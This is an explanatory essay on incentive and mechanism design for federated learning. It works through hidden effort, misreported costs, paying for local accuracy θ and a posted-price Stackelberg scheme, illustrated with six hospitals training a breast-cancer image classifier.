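# Mechanism Design for Honest Effort and Accuracy in Distributed Learning

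## Why a coordinator cannot simply ask for good local work

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party trains the model on its own machines and sends back the trained parameters, never its records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) widened the definition to include small groups of organisations, typically between 2 and 100, that cannot pool their data for legal or commercial reasons. A coordinator, often called the server, runs the training, and participants, called clients, do the local work. The coordinator cannot watch that work or see the data. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape the behaviour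 of self-interested people, supplies the tools for this situation.

A network of six hospitals might want a classifier that detects whether a small patch of a breast tissue slide image shows invasive ductal carcinoma, the most common invasive breast cancer. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (Ozturk, Atli and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a network by dividing the training cases from a public set of 277,524 image patches among six nodes.

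### One round of training

Most systems follow some version of Federated Averaging, the procedure that McMahan and colleagues proposed. One round goes like this:

1. The coordinator picks the hospitals for this round and sends each of them the current model and a training program.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patches, making E passes over them.
3. Each hospital returns its trained model, wₖ for hospital k.
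4. The coordinator averages what it receives, giving more weight to hospitals with more data: w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where nₖ is the number of patches at hospital k and n is the total.

The averaged model then goes out again. Ozturk and colleagues stopped after at most five rounds; phone deployments may need 500 to 10,000.

The coordinator has to trust the hospitals for two of these quantities. It can ask a hospital for E passes, but it cannot see how many the hospital makes. A hospital with 30,000 patches that works in batches of 50 corrects the model 3,000 times in five passes and 600 times in one, but the coordinator receives a file of the same size and format either way. The hospital also reports its own nₖ. If all six hospitals hold 10,000 patches and one of them reports 50,000, its weight in the average rises from one sixth to one half. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic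 technique that shows the coordinator only the combined update. This protects patients but also prevents the coordinator from inspecting any hospital's individual file.

The same idea works without a server. In gossip learning, each hospital trains its model and then mixes it with those of its neighbours in a network: wᵢ = (1 − β) uᵢ + β × (average of the neighbours' models), where uᵢ is hospital i's own trained model and β is the weight given to the neighbours' average. On a ring, where each hospital has two neighbours, β = 2/3 gives all three models equal weight. *DICE* (2025), a study of how one participant's data influence others in decentralised learning, points out that connecting every hospital to every other with equal weights gives server-style averaging again. In Ozturk and colleagues' main experiment, the server version scored 0.8801 on the ROC-AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing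 and 1 is perfect, and the fully connected version without a server scored 0.8751.

So the server adds little accuracy here. It matters more for incentives because it can collect reports and make payments, and Avent and colleagues expect incentive schemes to be harder to build without a trusted server. The experiment provides no evidence about incentives because one research team ran all six nodes, and every node followed its instructions.

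### Four ways to fall short

Taking part in distributed learning requires work from hospitals. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, describe three years of building a health data network across nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Every site needed people who could run, debug and validate training jobs, firewall settings alone took weeks, and every model update required a security review. They write that partners' equipment in such networks may range from a single graphics processor to large clusters. They do not accuse any partner of cheating, but a participant might deviate when the work and resources required are substantial, differ between sites and are hard to see from outside. It can do so in four ways.

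A hospital can train less than it was asked to. It might make one pass over its data instead of five, or return the model it received with a little noise added. How much this matters depends on how far the hospital got with its local problem. Researchers express this as local relative accuracy, the share of the possible improvement left unachieved. The best-known real case comes from outside machine learning. SETI@home spread the analysis of radio-telescope data over volunteers' home computers, and some volunteers altered early versions of its software to upload junk as finished work because that moved them up a leaderboard.

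A hospital can also misreport its costs, for example by telling the coordinator that training will take €4,000 of staff time and computing when €3,000 would be enough. It may still do the work well, but the coordinator overpays. False reports of capacity can do more harm. *MURIM* (2025), a reputation scheme for federated learning, treats truthful resource reports as essential because many participants lack the computing power for intensive training.

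A participant can also lie about its data or the quality it achieved, which changes what the coordinator thinks it has received. It might inflate its patch count, as in the example above, or claim 92% local accuracy for a model that reached 80%. Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, call self-reporting the most straightforward way to evaluate contributions and list schemes that pay participants based on the data size or computing capacity they report.

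Finally, a hospital can train in full and then alter its update to gain an advantage. Two of the six hospitals may compete for the same patients, and each would like the better classifier. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) model participants who send a distorted update while keeping a clean copy in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*. Paying for effort does not prevent this, because the hospital did the training.

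### Utility, hidden effort and hidden information

A participant's utility is its reward minus its cost. The reward may include the value of the shared model as well as money. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) uses a common, narrower definition, expected payment minus the cost of effort, which assumes that participants are indifferent to risk.

Suppose the coordinator pays each hospital a flat €5,000 for the whole run and asks for five passes per round. Over the run, five passes per round cost the hospital €3,000 and one pass per round costs €600. The hospital therefore keeps €2,000 if it does what was asked and €4,400 if it does only one pass.

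The hospital also wants a good classifier, but its model is one of six in the average. If its extra passes improve the final classifier by an amount worth €500 to that hospital, skipping them still leaves it €1,900 better off, and the other five hospitals bear the rest of the loss.

This is a problem of *hidden effort*, which economists call moral hazard, because the coordinator does not see how many passes the hospital made. The coordinator also faces a problem of *hidden information*, or adverse selection, because it does not know the hospital's type t, a private characteristic such as its true cost of €3,000. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes hidden information as the problem of getting people to be honest and hidden effort as the problem of getting them to be obedient. Misreported costs and patch counts are problems of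 hidden information, while skipped passes are a problem of hidden effort. A false claim about achieved quality involves both, since the hospital lies about the result of work that nobody saw. Distorting an update is also a hidden action, even though it is not shirking.

### When honest work is the best choice

A mechanism is the published rule that turns what participants report or deliver into payments, penalties or access to the model. It must first satisfy two conditions.

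*Individual rationality* means that taking part leaves a participant at least as well off as staying out. If taking part costs a hospital €3,000, and we ignore the value of the model, the hospital will refuse a payment of €2,500. Tu and colleagues set the threshold at a utility of zero, which is right when staying out brings nothing. A hospital that could train a passable classifier on its own slides would gain something by staying out, so the mechanism must leave it at least that well off.

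*Incentive compatibility* means that reporting truthfully, or doing the requested work, is the participant's best choice. The flat €5,000 fails this test by €1,900.

Reasonable-looking rules can also reward lying. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100. All values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at 0 and reports this honestly sells at 10 or 50, for an expected 30. If he claims 80, he sells only to a buyer who values it at 100, but the price is 90, so he expects 45. He therefore does better by lying, and a hospital would have the same incentive to overstate its costs if its coordinator split the difference on them.

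Myerson then repairs the rule. When exactly one side is eager to trade, that side now gets better terms, but the deal goes ahead with a probability of only 5/6. The seller now gets 33.33 by either lying or being honest. However, in one case out of twelve, a trade that would have helped both sides does not happen.

A participant's best choice can depend on what the others do. A *dominant strategy* is best whatever they do. If the coordinator can verify the work and pays €4,000 to every hospital that completes it, a hospital with a cost of €3,000 should accept and do the work, regardless of the other five. A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker condition, in which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose the coordinator pays €5,000 only to hospitals whose updates agree with the rest. If the other five train properly, the sixth does best to train as well. But if the other five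 all return the model unchanged, the sixth earns most by doing the same. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, and training is not a dominant strategy. When hospitals do not know each other's types, theorists use the Bayesian version of Nash equilibrium, in which each choice is best on average over the types the others might have.

### The revelation principle

There are endless possible mechanisms, including auctions, menus, negotiations and point systems, but a designer need not search them all. In the 1970s, several economists independently found the *revelation principle*, which is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a direct mechanism with the same outcome, in which participants simply report their types and honesty is an equilibrium.

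The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the proof in a paragraph. Suppose that in some bidding scheme a hospital of type t sends the message m(t). For example, a hospital with a cost of €3,000 always bids €4,000. In a new scheme, the coordinator asks for the true cost and adds the padding, treating a report of t as if it were the bid m(t). A hospital that falsely reports t′ gets what the bid m(t′) would have brought it in the old scheme. It could have made that bid before and chose not to, so it has no reason to lie now, and the outcome is unchanged.

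This lets designers write honesty as a set of inequalities, one for each lie that a participant of a given type might tell, and look for the best rule that satisfies them. If no truthful mechanism achieves a goal, no other mechanism achieves it in equilibrium either.

Myerson's general version of the revelation principle also covers hidden actions. A trustworthy mediator collects the reports and recommends an action to each participant, and reporting honestly and obeying must together be an equilibrium. But payments can depend only on what the mediator sees, and the principle does not make a delivered result observable. If the files from one training pass and from five look the same to the coordinator, both earn the same payment, and the hospital will choose the cheaper option even if it reported its cost honestly. The coordinator therefore needs a signal that varies with the work done.

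The principle also does not rule out bad equilibria alongside the good one, as the Academy's survey stresses. The example of six unchanged models shows how that could happen. The principle depends on confidential reporting as well. Under Myerson's repaired rule, if the seller learns that the buyer is eager before reporting his own value, he again gains by lying.

Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié (2004) observe in *Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms* that traditional mechanism design lets participants strategise only about what they report, whereas on a network they also run the computation. They call a system faithful if a self-interested participant's best course has the same externally visible effects as the behaviour the designer suggested. They concede that many users of BitTorrent, the file-sharing program they analysed, ran the software as supplied because modifying it took effort or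 never occurred to them. Six hospitals running the coordinator's program on its default settings might behave much the same way. This is only slightly reassuring when the number of passes can be changed in a configuration file and one person's modified program can spread to everybody else.

### Self-interest and malice

All of this assumes that participants respond to rewards. The Byzantine–Altruistic–Rational model, which *SoK* (2019), a survey of security models for cryptocurrencies, credits to Aiyer and colleagues, separates participants who fit this assumption from those who do not. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) defines altruistic participants as those who always follow the protocol, rational ones as those who deviate when doing so benefits them, and Byzantine ones as those who may do anything. In *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, Hewa Kaluannakkage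 and Buyya (2025) consider it unrealistic to expect participants in real distributed systems to simply follow the protocol, a stronger claim than the BitTorrent experience supports. Still, a designer who plans for rational participants loses little if some turn out to be altruistic.

An expected fine of €3,000 stops a hospital that would gain €1,900 by skimping, but not an attacker willing to lose €100,000 to ruin the classifier. Dorner and colleagues cite results showing that, in the worst case, colluding attackers slow learning by an amount that depends on their share of the group and does not vanish as more participants join. To defend against them, a coordinator needs measures such as robust averaging and access control.

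Papers do not always use motive to separate malicious behaviour from self-interest. *DICE* (2026), a blockchain scheme for customising pretrained models (unrelated to its 2025 namesake), lists three forms of malicious behaviour: poisoning the model, copying others' updates to collect undeserved rewards, and failing to respond. Copying for money is ordinary self-interest, and the right payment rule can make it unprofitable. Failing to respond may only mean that a server crashed, and a harsh fine for it would mostly drive honest hospitals away. A hospital that distorts its update to weaken a rival and gain patients is also acting from self-interest.

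### The order of the designer's decisions

The designer must first define "good local work" as a number, because every payment depends on some measure of it. If the coordinator can observe that measure and knows roughly what the work costs, it can post a single price and let each hospital decide how much accuracy to supply. If costs are private and differ widely, a menu of contracts may do better, though it pays some hospitals more than their costs.

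Both approaches assume that the coordinator can check the work it bought. When it cannot observe effort, it has to test the results and base payment on the test. Without a trusted test set, it has to compare participants with one another. A coordinator with no money has to offer access to the model, or to a better version of it, as the reward. If the participants are competitors, the rules must remove the gain from distorting an update. The designer then has to run the mechanism over many rounds, with participants who learn how it works, and find out whether they behave as the theory predicts.

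## Choosing which measure of local quality to pay for

Local relative accuracy, θ, has the most theory behind it of the numbers a coordinator could pay for. Results from optimisation relate θ to both the number of training rounds and the computing a participant must do, so a designer can work out what a given θ is worth and what it costs to achieve. However, only the participant can compute θ.

### What θ measures

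Ma, Konečný and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Optimization with Arbitrary Local Solvers*, did not have payments in mind. They wanted each machine in a network to be free to run any training algorithm, and they needed one number for how well it had done. In each round a participant faces a local problem, which combines its own data with the current state of the shared model. Write G for the loss on that problem, so that smaller is better. Then

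θ = (G(returned) − G(best)) / (G(start) − G(best)).

Suppose a hospital's loss is 0.70 at the start of the round and the lowest it could reach is 0.20. If one pass over its patches lowers the loss to 0.45, half of the possible improvement remains and θ = 0.5. If every further pass halves what remains, θ is 1/32, or about 0.03, after five passes in total. A hospital that returns the model unchanged has θ = 1.

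Training algorithms involve chance, so Ma and colleagues apply the definition to the average result. *Federated Multi-Task Learning* (Smith, Chiang and colleagues, 2017) uses the ratio itself, with a separate value for each participant in each round. Participants normally set θ indirectly, by choosing a number of passes or a stopping rule.

### What accuracy costs and what it saves

Two formulas make θ an economic quantity. Pandey, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A Crowdsourcing Framework for On-Device Federated Learning*, build a payment scheme on them:

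- global rounds = ζ ln(1/ε) / (1 − θ)
- local iterations per round = γ ln(1/θ)

Here ε is the target global error, ζ is a constant of the training problem, and γ measures how difficult the participant's local problem is.

The first formula comes from compounding the error reduction over rounds. Suppose that perfect local solutions would remove a fraction s of the remaining global error in each round. Solutions of accuracy θ then remove at least a fraction s(1 − θ). After H rounds, the error is at most (1 − s(1 − θ))^H times its starting value, which is no more than e^(−Hs(1−θ)) times that value. This exponential falls to ε when H reaches ln(1/ε)/(s(1 − θ)), so ζ is 1/s. With s = 0.1 and a target of one hundredth of the starting error, training takes about 92 rounds at θ = 0.5, about 48 at θ = 0.03 and about 46 at θ = 0.

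The second formula holds when each iteration removes the same share of the remaining local error. The hospital above halves that error with every pass, so its γ is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 passes. Each further halving of θ takes one more pass and saves fewer rounds than the previous halving did.

Ma and colleagues put the two sides together: total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time for communication plus local work in each round. If T is the communication time per round, and we drop the factors that do not depend on θ, the designer wants to minimise

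(T + γ ln(1/θ)) / (1 − θ).

Take T = 5 and γ = 1.

| θ | Relative number of rounds, 1/(1 − θ) | Time per round, 5 + ln(1/θ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 5.69 | 11.39 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.61 | 8.26 |
| 0.12 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 8.09 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 8.00 | 8.42 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 9.61 | 9.70 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/θ = 1 + T/γ + ln(1/θ), which here gives θ ≈ 0.12. Sloppy work at θ = 0.5 ends up 41% above the minimum, and excessive care at θ = 0.01 ends up 20% above it. Any θ from 0.05 to 0.2 comes within about 4% of the minimum, so a coordinator has little reason to pay for a precise θ. A rough measure it could trust would serve it better than an exact but untrustworthy one.

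Ma and colleagues advise running the local algorithm for about as long as a round of communication takes. Taken literally, that means 5 units of local work in this example and a total of 10.07, which is 24% above the optimum, reached with only 2.1 units of local work. The advice gives the right order of magnitude, and they also recommend trying several settings.

The best θ depends only on the ratio T/γ. If communication were ten times slower, the optimum would drop to 0.018. For a hospital whose local problem is twice as hard (γ = 2), the optimum would rise to 0.19. A single standard will therefore be too strict for some participants and too loose for others.

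There is also a limit to how far the coordinator can reduce the number of rounds by paying for accuracy. *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization* (2015) proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, a high-accuracy solution may take many rounds even if the local machines have unlimited computing power. *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption* (2026) shows how much exact local solutions help in one popular algorithm, FedDyn. If exact solutions guarantee that the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − q each round, inexact ones guarantee 1 − q/2. With q = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 90 rounds with inexact solutions and 44 with exact ones, and more local accuracy can't lower that bound further.

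### Convexity and the slowest participant

The formulas assume that the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The logarithm in the first formula requires strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere.

They also assume that everybody reaches the same θ. When participants differ, Pandey and colleagues put the largest θ into the formula, so the worst participant determines the bound on the number of rounds. If five hospitals reach 0.12 and the sixth reaches only 0.9, the bound is nearly nine times what it would be if all six reached 0.12. By this bound, the coordinator gains nothing by paying the first five hospitals to do better and should spend its money on the sixth.

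That is a worst-case bound, and Smith and colleagues obtain a milder one. Their method, MOCHA, trains a separate but related model for each participant and counts anyone who drops out of a round as having θ = 1. Their formula replaces the largest θ with p + (1 − p)θ′, where p is the highest chance that any participant contributes nothing in a given round and θ′ is the worst average accuracy when participants do contribute. With p = 0.1 and θ′ = 0.12, this comes to 0.21, and training needs only about 11% more rounds than it would with no dropouts. In their simulations, training also tolerated fairly frequent dropouts, but it converged to the wrong solution when one participant never sent an update. An incentive scheme can therefore allow occasional skipping with little slowdown, but it needs to deter permanent free riding.

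According to Smith and colleagues, a participant's θ depends in practice on the size and difficulty of its data, its hardware, its network connection, its battery and the deadline. A coordinator that pays for θ therefore pays for easy data and fast machines as well as effort.

### Neural networks

An image classifier like the hospitals' is normally a neural network, whose loss is not convex. Nobody knows the best attainable loss on such a problem, so nobody can compute θ. Smith and colleagues state that MOCHA does not apply to these models.

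*Relative-Error Composite Federated Optimization with One Server-Side Proximal Step per Round* (Dai, Pan and Yan, 2026) offers a replacement that does not require the best loss. Each participant's local problem includes a penalty for moving far from the shared model, and the participant stops once the remaining slope of that problem is small compared with the distance it has moved. A hospital that returns the model unchanged has moved no distance, so it fails the test unless there was nothing left to improve. Each participant runs the test on its own data, and the server does not check it. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a server-side test requires extra communication whenever a participant fails. But if a coordinator pays on the result, the lack of checking is the same weakness that θ has.

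Tightening ε also increases the number of rounds more sharply in non-convex problems. In the convex formula, going from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the rounds. In Dai and colleagues' non-convex bound, rounds grow as 1/ε², so the same change multiplies them by 100. Their ε measures how far the model is from a point where small changes stop helping, and reaching such a point is a weaker goal than finding the best model. Jiang, Rodomanov and Stich (2025), in *Non-Convex Federated Optimization under Cost-Aware Client Selection*, find that communication and local computing both scale as 1/ε² in their method, with constants that depend on how dissimilar the participants' data are. They too count local time by the slowest participant in each round.

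Dissimilar data limit the value of local work even when the loss is convex. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, bound the error of plain federated averaging after R rounds of K local steps each. Part of the bound shrinks as K grows, but the part that reflects differences between participants' data shrinks only with R, so beyond some point more local steps barely lower the bound. *Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) finds no such limit for logistic regression, a simple classification method, when some model can classify every training example correctly. After enough rounds, the error then falls as 1/(KR), so increasing K reduces it as much as increasing R by the same factor.

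Researchers who train language models across distant machines count local steps. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), a model with a billion parameters reached a loss of 2.49 whether the machines synchronised at every step or every 30 steps. At 100 steps, a variant of the method did slightly worse, but the gap narrowed as models grew. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) also found that longer intervals raised the loss, but less so for larger models. The exception was an interval of a single step, which did worst. A contract can specify "30 steps" far more easily than "θ = 0.12". But no simple formula like 1/(1 − θ) links the number of steps to the value of the result, so the coordinator has to find a good number with a trial run. The coordinator also still cannot see whether a participant took the steps.

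### Other things a coordinator could pay for

| Measure | Who can compute it | From what | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local relative accuracy θ | The participant | Its private training data | Report a false θ, or train on easy or meaningless data |
| Held-out test accuracy | Anyone with the individual update and a test set | The test set | Return the received model in disguise, or train on leaked test cases |
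| Number of samples | The participant | Its own records | Inflate the count or pad the data with copies |
| Computing power supplied | The participant; the coordinator can guess from response times | Hardware logs, timing | Do fewer iterations at a lower speed |
| Data quality | The participant, or an auditor with access | Records, labels, timestamps | Falsify timestamps, or add a few good records for show |
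| Effect on the global model | A coordinator that sees every update | A test set | Register twice, or fit the update to the test set |

For convex problems, the *duality gap* gives an upper limit on θ. A participant can calculate a lower bound on the best attainable loss without finding the best model. The duality gap is the participant's own loss minus that bound, and its loss can exceed the best attainable loss by at most this amount. If the hospital that started at 0.70 has reached 0.215 and the bound is 0.195, its θ is at most 0.02/0.505, or about 0.04. An honest participant can use this limit to decide when to stop. But the coordinator cannot check the loss or the bound, because both are sums over the hospital's private patches.

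Even a valid certificate shows only how well a hospital solved its local optimisation problem. A hospital could assign random labels to 10,000 patches, train until θ = 0.01 and send a valid certificate with an update that damages the classifier. It could also train on 500 nearly identical patches, which would lower γ and let it reach a small θ with little computation. Pandey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming, in a footnote, that every participant has good-quality data.

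Test accuracy is the natural alternative because the coordinator can measure it without trusting participants' reports. To do so, the coordinator needs a test set that resembles the participants' data and access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The raw score is also a poor basis for payment. Late in training, the shared model might already score 90%, so a hospital that sends it back unchanged also scores 90%, while an honest hospital with unusual patients might return a model that scores 88%. Paying for improvement over the received model removes the reward for sending it back unchanged, but Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe free riders who subtract one shared model from the next and submit the difference as their own work. That difference reflects how the other participants' training moved the model in the previous round, so it may well raise the test score. Designing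 tests and audits that make such tricks unprofitable is a separate problem.

A sample count is easy to compute but hard to verify. A participant could turn 10,000 files into 50,000 by storing every patch five times, and an auditor who only counted files would find nothing wrong.

A phone could overstate the computing power it contributes, even though this seems a more tangible measure. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) proposes paying phones according to the processor speed they contribute. In its model, the time per iteration is inversely proportional to speed, and the energy per iteration rises with the square of speed. A phone that skipped half its iterations and ran the others at half speed would therefore return its update on time, using one eighth of the computing energy. Kang and colleagues would blacklist participants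 that misbehave and withhold their pay, but the coordinator would first have to detect the misbehavior.

Data quality matters more than any of these for the final model, and it is the hardest to define. *Incentive-boosted Federated Crowdsourcing* (Kang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scheme called iFedCrowd that pays for one aspect of it, freshness. The scheme defines freshness as one divided by the time since the participant collected its most recent sample, and it relies on participants to record the collection times themselves. Even if the records are honest, a participant who adds one new photograph to 10,000 old ones would earn the full freshness payment.

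A participant's effect on the global model is the measure closest to what the coordinator wants. The simplest way to estimate it is to drop each participant in turn and record how far the test score falls. But if two hospitals hold the same data, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined, so the two hospitals would split the credit equally. Computing it exactly requires a score for every subset of participants, which means 64 scores for six hospitals and more than a million for twenty. It also rewards false identities. If one of the two hospitals registers under a second name with the same data, its share of the credit rises from one half to two thirds.

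Where the coordinator has no test set it trusts, comparison with peers can take its place, with problems of its own.

### When paying for one thing costs another

All six measures omit some aspects of local quality, and those aspects can change once participants are paid for the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task increases effort on that task and reduces effort on the others.

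Suppose each hospital assigns a technician to the project, who can spend time either running the training or correcting wrong labels. She will work ten hours a week for a flat wage and does not mind how she divides them, so she spends five on each, as the coordinator asks. Suppose too that neither task is useful without the other, so that the week's work is worth €100 × (training hours) × (labelling hours), or €2,500. The coordinator now adds a bonus for low θ that works out at €20 per hour of training. Since she earns €20 more for every hour she moves from labelling to training, and does not mind which she does, she moves all of them. The week's work is then worth nothing, even if the bonus persuades her to work twelve hours.

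A smaller bonus would not help, because any positive amount is enough to shift the worker's effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

The example assumes that the technician works ten hours without a bonus, and that the two tasks compete for those hours without helping each other. A coordinator should check both assumptions. A hospital that treats the flat €5,000 purely as income would make one pass instead of five. Flat pay suits participants who want the model or take professional pride in the work, but it is a poor choice for phone owners who take part only for the money. In practice, correcting labels may also make the local problem easier and lower γ, in which case a bonus on θ would reward some of the cleaning too. However, deleting difficult borderline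 patches also lowers γ, and the classifier may need those patches most.

According to MIT Sloan, Holmström advises paying more for the important task or less for the tasks that compete with it, and using weak incentives or none where a task is hard to measure. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy, splitting the job so that one teacher earns bonuses for mathematics scores and another receives a salary for the teaching that tests do not capture. A hospital network could likewise pay a fixed salary for data curation at each site and a bonus for model training, provided different people do the two jobs.

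The coordinator can also pay for several measures at once, as iFedCrowd does. Its reward has one term for freshness and another for accuracy divided by completion time. The second term trades accuracy against speed, so a participant that reaches 40% accuracy in one hour earns as much from it as one that reaches 80% in two. Each extra measure covers something the others miss, but it needs its own price, and a badly chosen price misdirects effort just as a missing one does. Paying for θ alone is safest where the coordinator has separate grounds to trust the data, for example because pathologists labelled the slides to treat patients before anyone offered money for a model.

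## Posting one price for accuracy

The simplest way to buy accuracy is to announce a single rate r and pay every participant r(1 − θ). A participant that returns the model unchanged (θ = 1) gets nothing, and one that solves its local problem exactly (θ = 0) gets r. Each participant chooses how much accuracy to supply. Pandey and colleagues worked out this scheme for phones that train a model for a nearby server, with discounted mobile data as a possible reward.

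Economists call this leader-follower arrangement a Stackelberg game. The coordinator commits to a rate, and the participants then respond. If the coordinator can predict how they will respond to each rate, it can work backwards from those responses to the rate that suits it best. This method is called backward induction.

### The participant's choice

Pandey and colleagues give each participant the cost

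C(θ) = (1 + θ) × (νT + (1 − ν)γ ln(1/θ)).

The second bracket is the cost of one round, with communication time T and γ ln(1/θ) local iterations as before. The weight ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much communication counts relative to computing, and the factor 1 + θ is a proxy for the number of rounds.

The participant maximises r(1 − θ) − C(θ). It should keep training until a further small reduction in θ costs as much as it earns, which happens when r = −C′(θ). Differentiating the cost and rearranging gives

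1/θ + ln θ = (r + νT)/((1 − ν)γ) − 1.

The left side rises as θ falls, so each rate leads to exactly one θ, provided the right side is at least 1. With ν = 0.5, T = 1 and γ = 1, the condition becomes 1/θ + ln θ = 2r.

| Rate r | θ chosen | Payment | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.41 | −0.73 |
| 1.70 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 1.57 | −0.21 |
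| 1.95 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 0.12 | 2.63 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| 8.50 | 0.05 | 8.08 | 2.10 | 5.98 |

### Why the right effort may come at a loss

A coordinator that wants θ = 0.2 would get r = 1.70 from the condition. If one unit is €1,000, the participant then receives €1,360 for work that costs it €1,570, so it would do better not to take part.

The condition misses this because it compares each θ only with slightly higher and lower ones, not with staying out. Even θ = 1 costs 1.00 in this model, since the participant still exchanges models with the coordinator, so a participant that has already signed up loses least by choosing θ = 0.2. A participant that is free to leave needs a rate of about 1.95, at which it supplies θ ≈ 0.18 and breaks even.

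A fixed fee would reduce the total payment slightly, from 1.61 to 1.57. The coordinator would keep the rate at 1.70 and add 0.21 for taking part. The participant would still choose θ = 0.2 because the fee doesn't depend on θ.

At high accuracy, the coordinator has the opposite problem and pays too much. To get θ = 0.05, it pays 8.08 for work that costs 2.10, because it pays for every unit of improvement at the high rate that only the last and hardest unit requires. If it knew the cost and could observe θ, it would do far better to offer 2.10 for reaching 0.05 and nothing otherwise.

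A slower connection lowers the rate needed to induce careful local work but raises the payment needed for the participant to take part. If T rises from 1 to 2, the rate needed for θ = 0.2 falls to 1.20, because each round costs the participant more and good local work saves rounds. But the participant's total cost rises to 2.17, and at that rate it receives only 0.96.

The same gap appears in Kang and colleagues' iFedCrowd, which posts a second rate, r₂, for fresh data. A participant's cost of freshness F is e^(δF), where δ depends on its sensors, so it chooses F = ln(r₂/δ)/δ. The participant loses money on this freshness unless r₂ is at least 2.72 times δ.

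### The coordinator's best rate

Pandey and colleagues let the coordinator value the global model at β(1 − 10^(−(ax + b))). Here x = ζ ln(1/ε) grows as the permitted global error ε shrinks, and a, b and β describe how much the coordinator cares. It allows at most δ rounds (a different δ from iFedCrowd's). Since the participant with the largest θ determines the number of rounds, the best it can reach is x = δ(1 − max θ). Once it substitutes the participants' responses for θ, only r remains to choose:

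value of the model − r × Σ(1 − θₖ(r)).

Their simulations use β = 10, δ = 10, a = 0.3 and b = 0, with four participants. If all four are like the participant in the table, the coordinator's best rate is about 0.60. At that rate, each participant trains to θ ≈ 0.57 and loses 0.97, while the coordinator ends up with 8.46. If participants are free to leave, the coordinator has to pay 1.95, and its payoff drops to 3.54. A flat offer of 1.26 for reaching θ = 0.52 would just cover their costs and leave the coordinator with 4.61.

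A posted rate is simple, but it isn't the cheapest tool when the coordinator knows the costs and sees θ. Pandey and colleagues chose a uniform rate because setting different prices, though more efficient, takes more information and computation.

### Dropping expensive participants

A coordinator can refuse updates worse than a threshold, θ_th. Participant k meets the threshold only if the rate is at least

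r̂ₖ = (1 − νₖ)γₖ(1 + 1/θ_th + ln θ_th) − νₖTₖ.

With a threshold of 0.2 and the other numbers as before, this minimum is 1.70 for γ = 1, 3.89 for γ = 2, 6.09 for γ = 3 and 10.48 for γ = 5. To satisfy the participant with γ = 5, the coordinator would have to pay everyone about six times what the participant with γ = 1 needs.

Choosing whom to keep looks like a hard problem, because thirty participants form more than a billion possible groups. But any rate that satisfies an expensive participant also satisfies every cheaper one, so only thirty of those groups matter. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

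1. Sort the participants by r̂ₖ, cheapest first.
2. Find the best rate for the whole group. Keep it as a candidate if it exceeds the minimum of the most expensive member.
3. Remove that member and repeat until nobody is left.
4. Choose the candidate rate that gives the coordinator the highest payoff.

The number of pricing problems grows in proportion to the number of participants. But the minimum r̂ₖ comes from the same first-order condition as before, so a coordinator using the algorithm should raise any r̂ₖ that is below the participant's break-even rate to that rate.

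Pandey and colleagues use a separate model to choose the threshold. They assume that applicants' accuracies are spread evenly over a range, and the coordinator weighs a better global model against the number of applicants it accepts. With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, β = δ = 10, a = 0.35 and b = −1, the best threshold is about 0.29 for four applicants and 0.46 for fifty. The coordinator is less selective with more applicants because the formula counts every accepted participant as a benefit and leaves out what the coordinator pays them. The formula also treats accuracy as random instead of as a response to the rate. I would not rely on this part of the scheme to set a budget.

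### What the simulations found

Pandey and colleagues simulated four participants with equally good connections and with ν drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.5. Their algorithm did as well as an exhaustive search, and its rates were up to 22% lower than those of a baseline that pays enough to bring even the worst participant up to the threshold. When they also drew γ at random, between 1 and 5, the gap widened to 71% at a threshold of 0.2, where the algorithm offered 5.22 and the baseline 18.

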